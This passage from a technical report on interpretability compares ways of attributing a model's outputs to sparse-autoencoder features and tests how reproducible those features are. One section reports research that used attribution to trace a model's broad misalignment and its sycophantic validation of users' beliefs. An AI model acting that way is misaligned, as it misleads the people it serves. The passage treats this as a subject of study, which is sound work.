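| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 |

At an activation of 3, removing the feature lowers the logit by 3. But the curve is nearly flat at that point, with a slope of 0.25, so the first-order estimate is a fall of only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which misses three quarters of the effect.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between the baseline and the activation:

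(f* − fᵢ) × average of ∂m/∂f between f* and fᵢ

The exact average gives the true effect of changing one feature on its own. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, which introduces an error. Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points that include the baseline but not the original activation, which gives 3.62 in the example. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten, but includes the original activation instead of the baseline, which gives 2.50. With 100 points, the method of Marks and colleagues gives 3.06.

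Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. The first-order estimate was accurate for most features and error terms but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. Integrated gradients requires more computation, which grows with the number of points and with the number of layers, because features that depend on one another need separate calculations.

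### What could change the output and what did

A feature's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that feature's activation. Multiplying the gradient by the activation's change from a baseline gives an attribution, which estimates how much the feature changed the output relative to that baseline. With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature with a gradient of 2 has an attribution of 0, while a feature with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 6 has an attribution of 3.

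In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) recommend using gradients to find features that can steer a model towards a given text, and attributions to find features that caused the model to produce it. They add that attribution works best on text the model itself produced, because the aim is to explain why the model wrote it.

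### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use these estimates to find a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for one behaviour. They treat each feature and each SAE error at each token position as a separate node. They call a node's total effect its "indirect effect", a term from causal analysis for the part of an input's effect that passes through the node. It therefore includes what this report calls the direct effect.

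Marks and colleagues tested their method mainly on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearer noun is plural. In a second version of the sentence, they changed "athlete" to "athletes". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For each node, they estimated how this difference would change if the node's activation were replaced with its value in the other sentence. The circuit contains the nodes whose average effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

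To test a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with its average at that position and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m(empty) is the result when every node has its average value. If the full model favours the correct verb by 5 logits, the circuit by 4 and the empty circuit by 1, faithfulness is 3/4. They also tested completeness by removing the circuit and keeping everything else. The same formula should then give a value near zero, because the rest of the model should no longer be able to do the task.

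Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds. Marks and colleagues measured this only from layer 2 onwards, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words, which may not appear in the test sentences.

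Circuits that people can examine in detail explain less of the model's behavior. For the "athlete" sentences, Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some nodes detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others the boundaries of the relative clause, and later ones promote a particular verb form.

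They also checked whether removing features with large estimated effects changed the output. They trained a profession classifier on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, then found 67 features with large estimated effects on its output. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. The classifier's agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. The features identified by the estimates therefore had a large real effect, although on a classifier's output rather than on the next token.

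### How reliable is the faithfulness score?

Researchers repeated the agreement test on Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs and posted preliminary results online. They found that faithfulness can be misleading when the model doesn't clearly favour either verb. If the full model favours the correct verb by 0.5 and the empty circuit by 0.4, a circuit that favours it by 0.9 has a faithfulness of 5, and a few such sentences can distort the average.

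When the group kept only sentences in which the model favoured the correct verb by more than 4 logits, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, which the average doesn't reflect. These figures are a good reason to report how faithfulness varies between sentences. They don't show that the original Pythia results were too high, because the group used a different model and selected nodes with the first-order estimate.

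### What do the error nodes carry?

Features only partly explain a circuit that depends on error nodes. In Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for roughly 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

The group studying Gemma-2-2B tried to find out why. They used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, in every layer except the final two. This lowered faithfulness to 0.13. They then reset selected features to their activations in the undamaged model:

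| Restored features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The layer 18 feature for plural subjects | No improvement |
| The top 25 in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The top 25 in layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.85 |
| As few as three from layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

Removing errors from four layers at a time did the most damage in layers 14 to 17 and very little from layer 18 onwards. Together, these results suggest that the earlier errors help the model choose a verb mainly by influencing a small group of later features.

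These results are weaker evidence about what the errors contain, because restoring features that already encode whether the subject is plural could repair many kinds of earlier damage. The group prefers the explanation that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and that the SAEs detect them only once they are complete. But the errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. Restoring features also did not compensate for removing the error in the final layer.

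Whatever the errors contain, the importance of an SAE's features can depend heavily on the layer. In layer 16, much of the effect on the verb may appear under the error, while a few layers later it appears under features with clear labels.

### Attribution for whole completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, used attribution to find features that make a model write undesirable text. They typically use an SAE with two million features, so testing every feature with its own run would be too expensive. Instead, they estimate how much each feature in the prompt contributes to the loss L of a completion, which is low when the model considers the completion likely:

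δ(i, t) = −(g_t · dᵢ) × ((a_t − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a_t is the activation vector at prompt token t, ā is its average over many other prompts, and g_t is the gradient of L with respect to a_t. The score is the estimated rise in loss if the projection of a_t onto the feature's decoder direction were set to its average. A positive score means this part of the activations made the completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the corresponding average for a completion without the undesirable behaviour, given the same prompt.

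The formula uses the projection a_t · dᵢ instead of the activation fᵢ from the SAE's encoder. This is simpler but can assign an effect to an inactive feature. Suppose two decoder directions have length one and a dot product of 0.5. If only the first feature is active, with an activation of 4, its vector has a projection of 2 onto the second direction, so the second feature can receive a sizeable score even though it is inactive at that token.

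The loss also covers the whole completion, so the score shows whether a feature made the text more likely but not which words it promoted. A large effect on one word and small effects on many could produce the same score. Measuring the effect on a particular token requires that token's own log probability or logit.

They tested the method on two models with undesirable behaviour. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The first test used 35 pairs of completions and the second used 148. In each test, they compared the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution to the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one.

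In both tests, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. GPT-5 graded the steered completions. The same feature ranked first both times. Its highest-scoring tokens under the logit lens included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it was most active on political argument, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, the largest increases of any feature tested.

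This is good evidence that attribution is useful for shortlisting features. It is less direct evidence that the individual scores are accurate, because steering doesn't measure what a feature contributed to the original completions.

### RelP

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging slopes from many runs. RelP, short for relevance patching, uses the same number of runs as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. They leave the model's output unchanged and apply only when calculating attributions:

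| Operation | RelP's rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Activation functions of the form x × σ(x) | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Multiplication of two signals in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient to each signal |

The saturating example shows why this can help. The function 4f / (1 + f) is f multiplied by 4 / (1 + f), and this second factor equals 1 when the activation f is 3. Treating the factor as a constant gives a slope of 1, so the estimated fall in the logit from removing the feature is 3 × 1 = 3, which is exactly the true effect. The rule is less accurate for partial changes. If the activation falls from 3 to 1, the logit falls by 1, but RelP predicts a fall of 2 and the ordinary gradient predicts 0.5.

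The other rules make the attributions add up to the output. When a gated MLP multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each, which adds up to 6. Freezing the normalisation divisor prevents the attributions from summing to zero. Arora and colleagues prove that these rules keep the total attribution the same as it passes back through the layers.

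However, attributions with a fixed total can't always match ablation effects. In the earlier example, either of two features for French text is enough to make a later neuron add 3 to the logit of "le", so removing one alone has no effect. If both are equally active, RelP assigns 1.5 to each. Integrated gradients also gives 1.5 to each if both activations rise from zero together, and 0 to each if they rise separately. Scores of 1.5 divide the joint effect fairly, but they are wrong as predictions of a single ablation's effect.

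Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well the fast estimates match the effects measured by replacing activations one component at a time. They used 100 pairs of sentences from the two-name task, in which the two sentences of each pair have different correct names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This was an extreme case, but RelP also did better across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

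These correlations are for whole vectors, not individual SAE features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared feature circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M, where RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients and needed less computation. RelP's advantage also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues ran it on a benchmark for circuits of attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. Averaged over five tasks, its error score of 0.08 equalled that of the best method using ordinary gradients.

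### Attribution graphs

A feature's total effect doesn't show which later features it passed through. MLPs make this difficult to work out with SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note that an SAE feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One feature's effect on another therefore passes through thousands of nonlinearities whose slopes depend on the text. They avoid this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, in which only a few features are active.

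In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model.

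This makes every step between two features linear. Fixed attention weights multiply the vectors at earlier positions by constants before adding them up, and fixed normalisation divides by a constant. If the matrix M combines all these steps from feature j to the output, the feature's effect on the logit of token t is

fⱼ × u(t) · (M dⱼ)

A feature that writes to several layers has one such term for each layer. Replacing u(t) with a second feature's encoder vector gives the first feature's effect on the second's input. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output logits and the transcoders' errors. The edges into a logit add up to that logit, apart from constant terms.

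If no attention layer follows the feature, the formula reduces to direct logit attribution. Otherwise, an edge also includes the feature's influence through the fixed attention weights, so a feature at an early token can have an edge directly to the next-token logit. Effects that pass through other transcoder features appear as chains of edges. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates these edges for models that already have transcoders.

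The graph leaves out some of the ways a feature can affect the output:

- It doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. A feature that acts by changing attention weights could have a large total effect but only weak edges. This could be a serious omission, given the many features Liu and Deng found that mainly influence attention.
- It ignores changes in the normalisation divisors.
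- Its error nodes have effects but no interpretation. Without the error nodes and the fixed values from the original model, the largest replacement model chose the same top token as the original on only about half of the prompts.
- Each edge is exact only while the same features stay active. Removing a feature may push others below their thresholds or activate new ones.

Transcoder features could also produce the same output as the original MLP through a different computation. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it by changing a feature's activation in that model and checking whether later features and logits change as predicted. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model takes to produce an output.

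### Are circuits of neurons just as sparse?

Arora and colleagues argue that much of the difference between 100 feature nodes and 1,500 neurons came from the choice of neurons and attribution method. That would make the difference weaker evidence for using SAE features as the units of explanation than it seemed. The neurons in the earlier comparison were individual entries of vectors such as the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP's hidden units, before its output matrix mixes them. Each hidden unit passes through its own nonlinearity, which makes the model more likely to use it for something specific than it is to use a single entry of the output that way.

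They repeated the agreement tests on Llama-3.1-8B using SAEs from Llama Scope. They used 300 pairs of sentences to select nodes and 40 others to test the circuits, measuring faithfulness and completeness by the logit difference between the two verb forms. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, circuits of hidden units were as small as SAE circuits, and about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

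RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and not at all for those trained on the residual stream. The SAEs had no obvious disadvantage in the comparison, because their circuits could include error nodes. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits of hidden units were also comparable to circuits of SAE features. Using wider SAEs in Gemma-2-2B made little difference.

Some of these neurons also have understandable roles. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large attributions and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state.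 For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

A small, faithful circuit of SAE features is weak evidence that the model itself computes with those features, because the same behaviour can have an equally compact description in neurons, which already exist in the model and leave no reconstruction error. An attribution depends on the units a researcher chooses, so the same 2 logits may be attributed to either an SAE feature or a group of neurons.

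SAE features may still be easier to understand than neurons. In Marks and colleagues' survey, people gave random features an average interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. But those neurons were again not restricted to the MLP's hidden units, so the result may not apply to the neurons Arora and colleagues used. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also compared circuit sizes on only four kinds of agreement sentence, and the result could differ for behaviour that depends on rarer or more abstract concepts.

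## Does a differently trained autoencoder give the same contributions?

Training a new SAE doesn't change the language model it describes. If two SAEs reconstruct the same layer, their feature contributions add up to the same logits once the bias, the error and the later layers are included. But they can divide a logit among features very differently, because many dictionaries reach a similar reconstruction error with a similar number of active features. Several training choices affect which dictionary results:

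| Choice | How it can change a feature |
|---|---|
| Seed | Training starts from different random directions and can settle on different features |
| Width | A wider dictionary has room for narrower features |
| L0 | If too few features can be active, one feature has to cover several concepts |
| Activation function | Features may or may not compete for a fixed number of places |
| Training text | A concept that never occurs in the text gets no feature |
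| Loss | Training can preserve the model's activations or its predictions |

### Splitting and absorption

Suppose one feature responds to French text. It is active on 2 per cent of tokens and adds 1.0 to the logit of "le" each time. A wider SAE might instead have a feature for French news and another for French fiction, each active on 1 per cent of tokens and each adding 1.0. This is feature splitting. At any French token, the contribution is the same in both SAEs, but the averages over all text differ:

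| Feature | Average contribution, narrow SAE | Average contribution, wide SAE |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.020 | – |
| French news | – | 0.010 |
| French fiction | – | 0.010 |
| The word "dans" | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The feature for "dans" moves from second place to first, although the model has not changed. Adding the contributions of the two French features restores the original ranking, but the researcher has to know that they belong together.

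Absorption moves a contribution to a different feature. Suppose a model has to name a word's first letter, and a general feature for words starting with L adds 1.0 to the logit of "L". A separate feature responds to "lion" and doesn't affect that logit. Both would be active on "lion". The SAE can reconstruct the same vector with one active feature fewer if the "lion" feature's decoder direction includes the general feature's direction:

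| Feature | "lake" | "lion", no absorption | "lion", with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with L | 1.0 | 1.0 | inactive |
| "lion" | inactive | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the general feature on "lion" now has no effect, even though the model still represents the first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the first-letter feature unexpectedly fails to activate and another feature has the causal effect instead. Tuning the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

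*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter task to measure both splitting and absorption. A simple classifier picks the features that best predict a letter. If its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rises by more than 0.03 when it can use one more feature, the letter's feature counts as split. Absorption is measured as how often the chosen features miss the letter. These tests measure how well features detect a letter, so an ablation is still needed to find which feature affects the logit.

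### How many features recur when only the seed changes?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature to exactly one feature in the other SAE, choosing pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

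By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function's many local optima, because training from different starting points can lead to different optima.

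Some of the features without a counterpart had clear meanings, so even an interpretable feature can be missing from another training run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly accurately where the feature was active. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

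Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that much better agreement is possible. They report an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs. This conflicts less with the earlier results than it appears to, because the average can be 0.80 even when most pairs fall below a threshold of 0.7. For example, this would happen if 42 per cent of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had a cosine of 0.67.

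Song and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. These conditions include perfect reconstruction and data that cover enough combinations of features. Real SAEs don't meet them. In artificial data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to one another. An SAE with more features than it needs can represent one true feature in several equally good ways, and each run may learn a different one.

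An autoencoder can reach low reconstruction error before training has settled on particular features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder directions are still barely reproducible across seeds.

### Do the features that recur matter more?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contain a decoder direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do. They then compared the main setting with other kinds of SAE:

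| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and that agreement falls as k or the width increases. Longer training improves agreement, but in the main TopK setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion training tokens.

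Gerasimov and colleagues compared the features' effects on predictions by removing random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the larger sets more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still raised the next-token loss much more.

This is reassuring about average effects but weaker evidence about individual predictions, because many unstable features respond to rare character strings. A feature that matters only after one such string would hardly change the average loss.

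Although the individual directions of unstable features differ across seeds, the unstable features from one SAE together span roughly the same part of activation space as those from another. Suppose a vector in this shared part adds 1.0 to a logit. One SAE might represent it with a single feature that contributes 1.0, and another with two features that contribute 1.6 and −0.6. The individual contributions differ, but the total is 1.0 in both cases. A group's total contribution could therefore be more reproducible than any one member's, though Gerasimov and colleagues compared directions, not contributions to logits.

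### Does a matched feature have the same effect?

Two features whose decoder directions have a cosine of 0.7 can still promote different tokens. If both directions have length one, the second equals 0.7 times the first plus 0.71 times a perpendicular unit vector. If the first direction has a score of 1 for a token and the perpendicular direction has a score of −1, the second feature's score is about zero.

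Karl Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether matched features have similar effects, though in image models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width.

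Li also gives a formula for how much the two features differ in what they add at the SAE's own layer. The squared difference, as a fraction of the first feature's squared size, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first feature's. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the result is 0.67. So two features can point almost the same way and still add very different vectors, because they are active on different tokens.

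Half the size corresponds to a squared difference of 0.25, which is possible only if c × ρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach 0.87, even if the features are always active together. Li used this limit to predict which pairs would pass the output test and was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in each setting. The same calculation can be done for a language model's SAEs without running the later layers, but its accuracy there is unknown.

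### What random baselines rule out

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether trained SAEs do better than SAEs with parts frozen at random values. Li's results show that the answer depends on the measure. In one setting, SAEs with random decoder directions left 18.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 10.5 per cent for trained SAEs. But no feature passed the output test when its partner came from an SAE with random directions. These SAEs had hundreds of active features per token, far more than most language-model SAEs, which makes it easier to reconstruct activations from arbitrary directions.

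Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that very few features recurred across seeds. Automatic descriptions of the features still predicted their activations well, so a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

### Width and L0

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that wider SAEs do more than add detail, so researchers can't simply look for the width at which features stop dividing. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on another SAE's decoder directions and found that many were combinations of features from a smaller SAE. They also showed that SAEs are incomplete, using a method called SAE stitching that combines features from SAEs of different sizes.

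Token scores split in the same way because the unembedding is linear. Suppose the decoder direction of a "French wine" feature is 0.7 times the "France" direction plus 0.7 times the "wine" direction, and these two directions have scores of 2 and 3 for "Bordeaux". The combined feature then has a score of 1.4 + 2.1 = 3.5. One SAE attributes 3.5 to a single feature, while another attributes 1.4 and 2.1 to separate features, but the total is the same. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE width that suits the task.

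An SAE with an unsuitable L0 can learn features that mix several true ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this on artificial data in which 11 true features are active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features. An L0 of 5 affected every feature and mixed those that often occur together. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many correctly.

Suppose French text and legal text often occur together, and the true legal direction adds 2 to the logit of "article". If the French feature's decoder direction includes 0.3 of the legal direction, the feature appears to add 0.6 to "article" even in a French recipe. The model adds nothing to that logit in the recipe, so another term, such as the reconstruction error, has to contribute −0.6 to cancel the 0.6.

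Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model's activations. In the first-letter tests, SAEs learned the cleanest features at an L0 between 25 and 100, which suggests that an L0 that is too low or too high can cause problems in real models too. Agreement across seeds can't identify the true L0, because it rises as k falls, and SAEs with too low an L0 might consistently learn the same mixed features.

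### Training text and training on the output

Paulo and Belrose kept the text and its order fixed, so their figures don't include the effect of changing the text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which training SAEs on text generated by the model itself improved agreement across seeds. The study attributes the lower agreement with other text partly to passages unlike anything the model was trained on.

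The ordinary reconstruction loss weights errors in all directions equally, even though some directions affect the prediction much more than others.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and minimised the KL divergence between the original and new token probabilities. This loss favours directions that affect predictions over those that only account for variance in the activations. Their training runs at three layers were robust to changing the random seed, which also changed the text samples.

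End-to-end training doesn't guarantee that a feature's measured contribution matches its role in the original model, because later layers could reach the same probabilities through different computations. One version of the method reduces this risk by also penalising errors in later layers' activations. The plain end-to-end loss doesn't require the autoencoder to reconstruct x closely, so the error term may account for more of the logit in an exact decomposition.

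### Comparing SAE families on single-token features

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, by Seonglae Cho and colleagues, compares SAE families using features that are easy to pair. A single-token feature responds to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". The study covers 3.9 million features from GPT-2 Small, three Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with the Llama architecture.

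Cho and colleagues first looked for these features by their 20 strongest activations. The strongest activation had to exceed the next by at least 30 per cent of its own value, at least 60 per cent of the 20 had to be on the same word, and the token had to be a complete word. The share of dictionary features that met these criteria was 46 times as large in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers say that a conversion step in LlamaScope changes the activations enough to make this method fail, so the ratio may reflect the detection method more than the features.

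For the ablations, they used only decoder directions. They calculated each direction's cosine similarity with every token's input embedding and took the token with the highest similarity as the feature's target. A feature qualified if that similarity exceeded 0.2 and its relative margin over the second-highest similarity was in the top 1 per cent for that layer.

They then set each feature to zero wherever it was active in 4,096 short texts, keeping the reconstruction error, and measured the change in the target token's logit. Each feature had five controls from the same SAE, with average activations within a factor of two of its own. After correction for multiple testing, single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls in 178 of 208 layers:

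| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Median logit change | Layers affecting a later layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
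| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Recovery is the share of features whose target token stays within twice its original rank after the ablation. Cho and colleagues measure this rank with the logit lens at the same layer. They interpret high recovery as redundancy, meaning other features make up for the missing one.

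The falls are statistically reliable, but most are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of one per cent. The controls are also a weak comparison, because most are unrelated to the target token. Cho and colleagues tried other controls whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the target token's embedding, and some of these had sizeable effects. In layer 1 of Llama, these closer controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects than the closer controls in eight of the nine layers tested.

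The target is also a token the model has just processed. A feature for "Manhattan" is active at "Manhattan", so the test measures how strongly the model predicts "Manhattan" again, even though the word rarely follows itself.

In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average logit change was −0.020 for features in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 for features in the last. But the total disruption of later layers was about seven times larger for features in the first quarter than for those in the last. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features act mainly on later layers and late features on the output.

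Part of this pattern may arise because earlier layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about three. If the total is a sum over later layers, this difference alone gives a ratio of about seven. The output effects don't follow the same pattern in Llama, where the average fall was largest at layer 1 (1.83) and shrank to about 0.1 near the end.

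### Is the SAE family responsible for the difference?

Cho and colleagues say that, on the same base model, GemmaScope and BatchTopK features are causally important while LlamaScope features are redundant. Their experiments don't support the claim about LlamaScope, because they applied it only to Llama and DeepSeek-R1 and didn't apply GemmaScope or BatchTopK to either model. They also report recovery curves for three SAE types on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, but none of the SAEs they list for that layer comes from LlamaScope. The difference between 62–71 per cent and 96–98 per cent could therefore come from the SAE family, the language model or both.

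Tied embeddings may explain part of it, though this is an inference that Cho and colleagues do not discuss or test. They selected features by alignment with the input embeddings but measured recovery through the unembedding. In Gemma, these are the same matrix, so a selected feature tends to have a high output score for its target token, and removing it tends to lower the token's rank. In Llama, they are separate, so the same method can select features with low output scores for their target tokens. Removing such a feature would hardly change the token's rank, whichever SAE it came from.

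No later layer runs between the ablation and the rank measurement, so high recovery doesn't show that anything compensated for the ablation. A token that already ranks in the lower half of the vocabulary automatically counts as recovered, because its rank can't double.

The results for Llama's final logits fit this explanation better than redundancy. If other features replaced the missing one, removing it should have little effect on the output, yet Llama had by far the largest median fall. Later layers may convert the input-token direction into output scores that the logit lens can't detect at the feature's own layer. Llama also had 328 qualifying features in layer 1 but only one in its last layer, while Gemma-2-9B still had 141 in its last layer.

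But tied embeddings can't be the whole explanation. GemmaScope features in Gemma-3-1B had 90.8 per cent recovery despite tied embeddings, and the median fall in DeepSeek-R1 was as small as in Gemma.

Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between families to the training recipe because two comparisons within Gemma gave opposite results:

| Comparison | Matched pairs | Average loss of rank | p |
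|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and GemmaScope, two models | 627 | 278 and 196 places | 0.004 |
| TopK and JumpReLU, one layer of Gemma-2-2B | 142 | 200 and 311 places | 0.036 |

GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, so we might expect an effect of the activation function alone to have the same sign in both rows. But BatchTopK differs from TopK, and the BatchTopK SAEs were also twice as wide as the GemmaScope ones. Recovery was almost the same for BatchTopK and GemmaScope (67.5 and 65.6 per cent, p = 0.41). Neither comparison includes LlamaScope.

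Whether TopK or JumpReLU features have the larger effect may also depend on the output measure and on L0. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, removing single-token features from TopK SAEs lowered the target logit by an average of 0.152 at k = 25, but by only 0.036 at k = 100. For JumpReLU SAEs, the drop was close to 0.04 at every L0 tested. TopK features therefore had the larger effect at k = 25 when measured by logits instead of ranks.

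The comparisons within Gemma show that a token's measured effect can depend on the SAE. For the "al" in "et al.", removing the matching feature at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The two SAE families affected a similar number of later layers for 93 per cent of matched code and mathematics features, but only 29 per cent of function-word features.

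Training SAEs with the LlamaScope recipe on Gemma, and with the GemmaScope recipe on Llama, would separate the effect of the SAE family from that of the model. Selecting Llama features by their alignment with the unembedding and measuring recovery again would test the tied-embeddings explanation with less compute.

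## How can features in two language models be matched?

The cosine between decoder directions from two SAEs is meaningful when both SAEs are for the same layer of one model, because they reconstruct the same vectors. SAEs for different models reconstruct different vectors, sometimes with different numbers of entries. For example, the residual stream has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so the dot product between a direction from one and a direction from the other is undefined.

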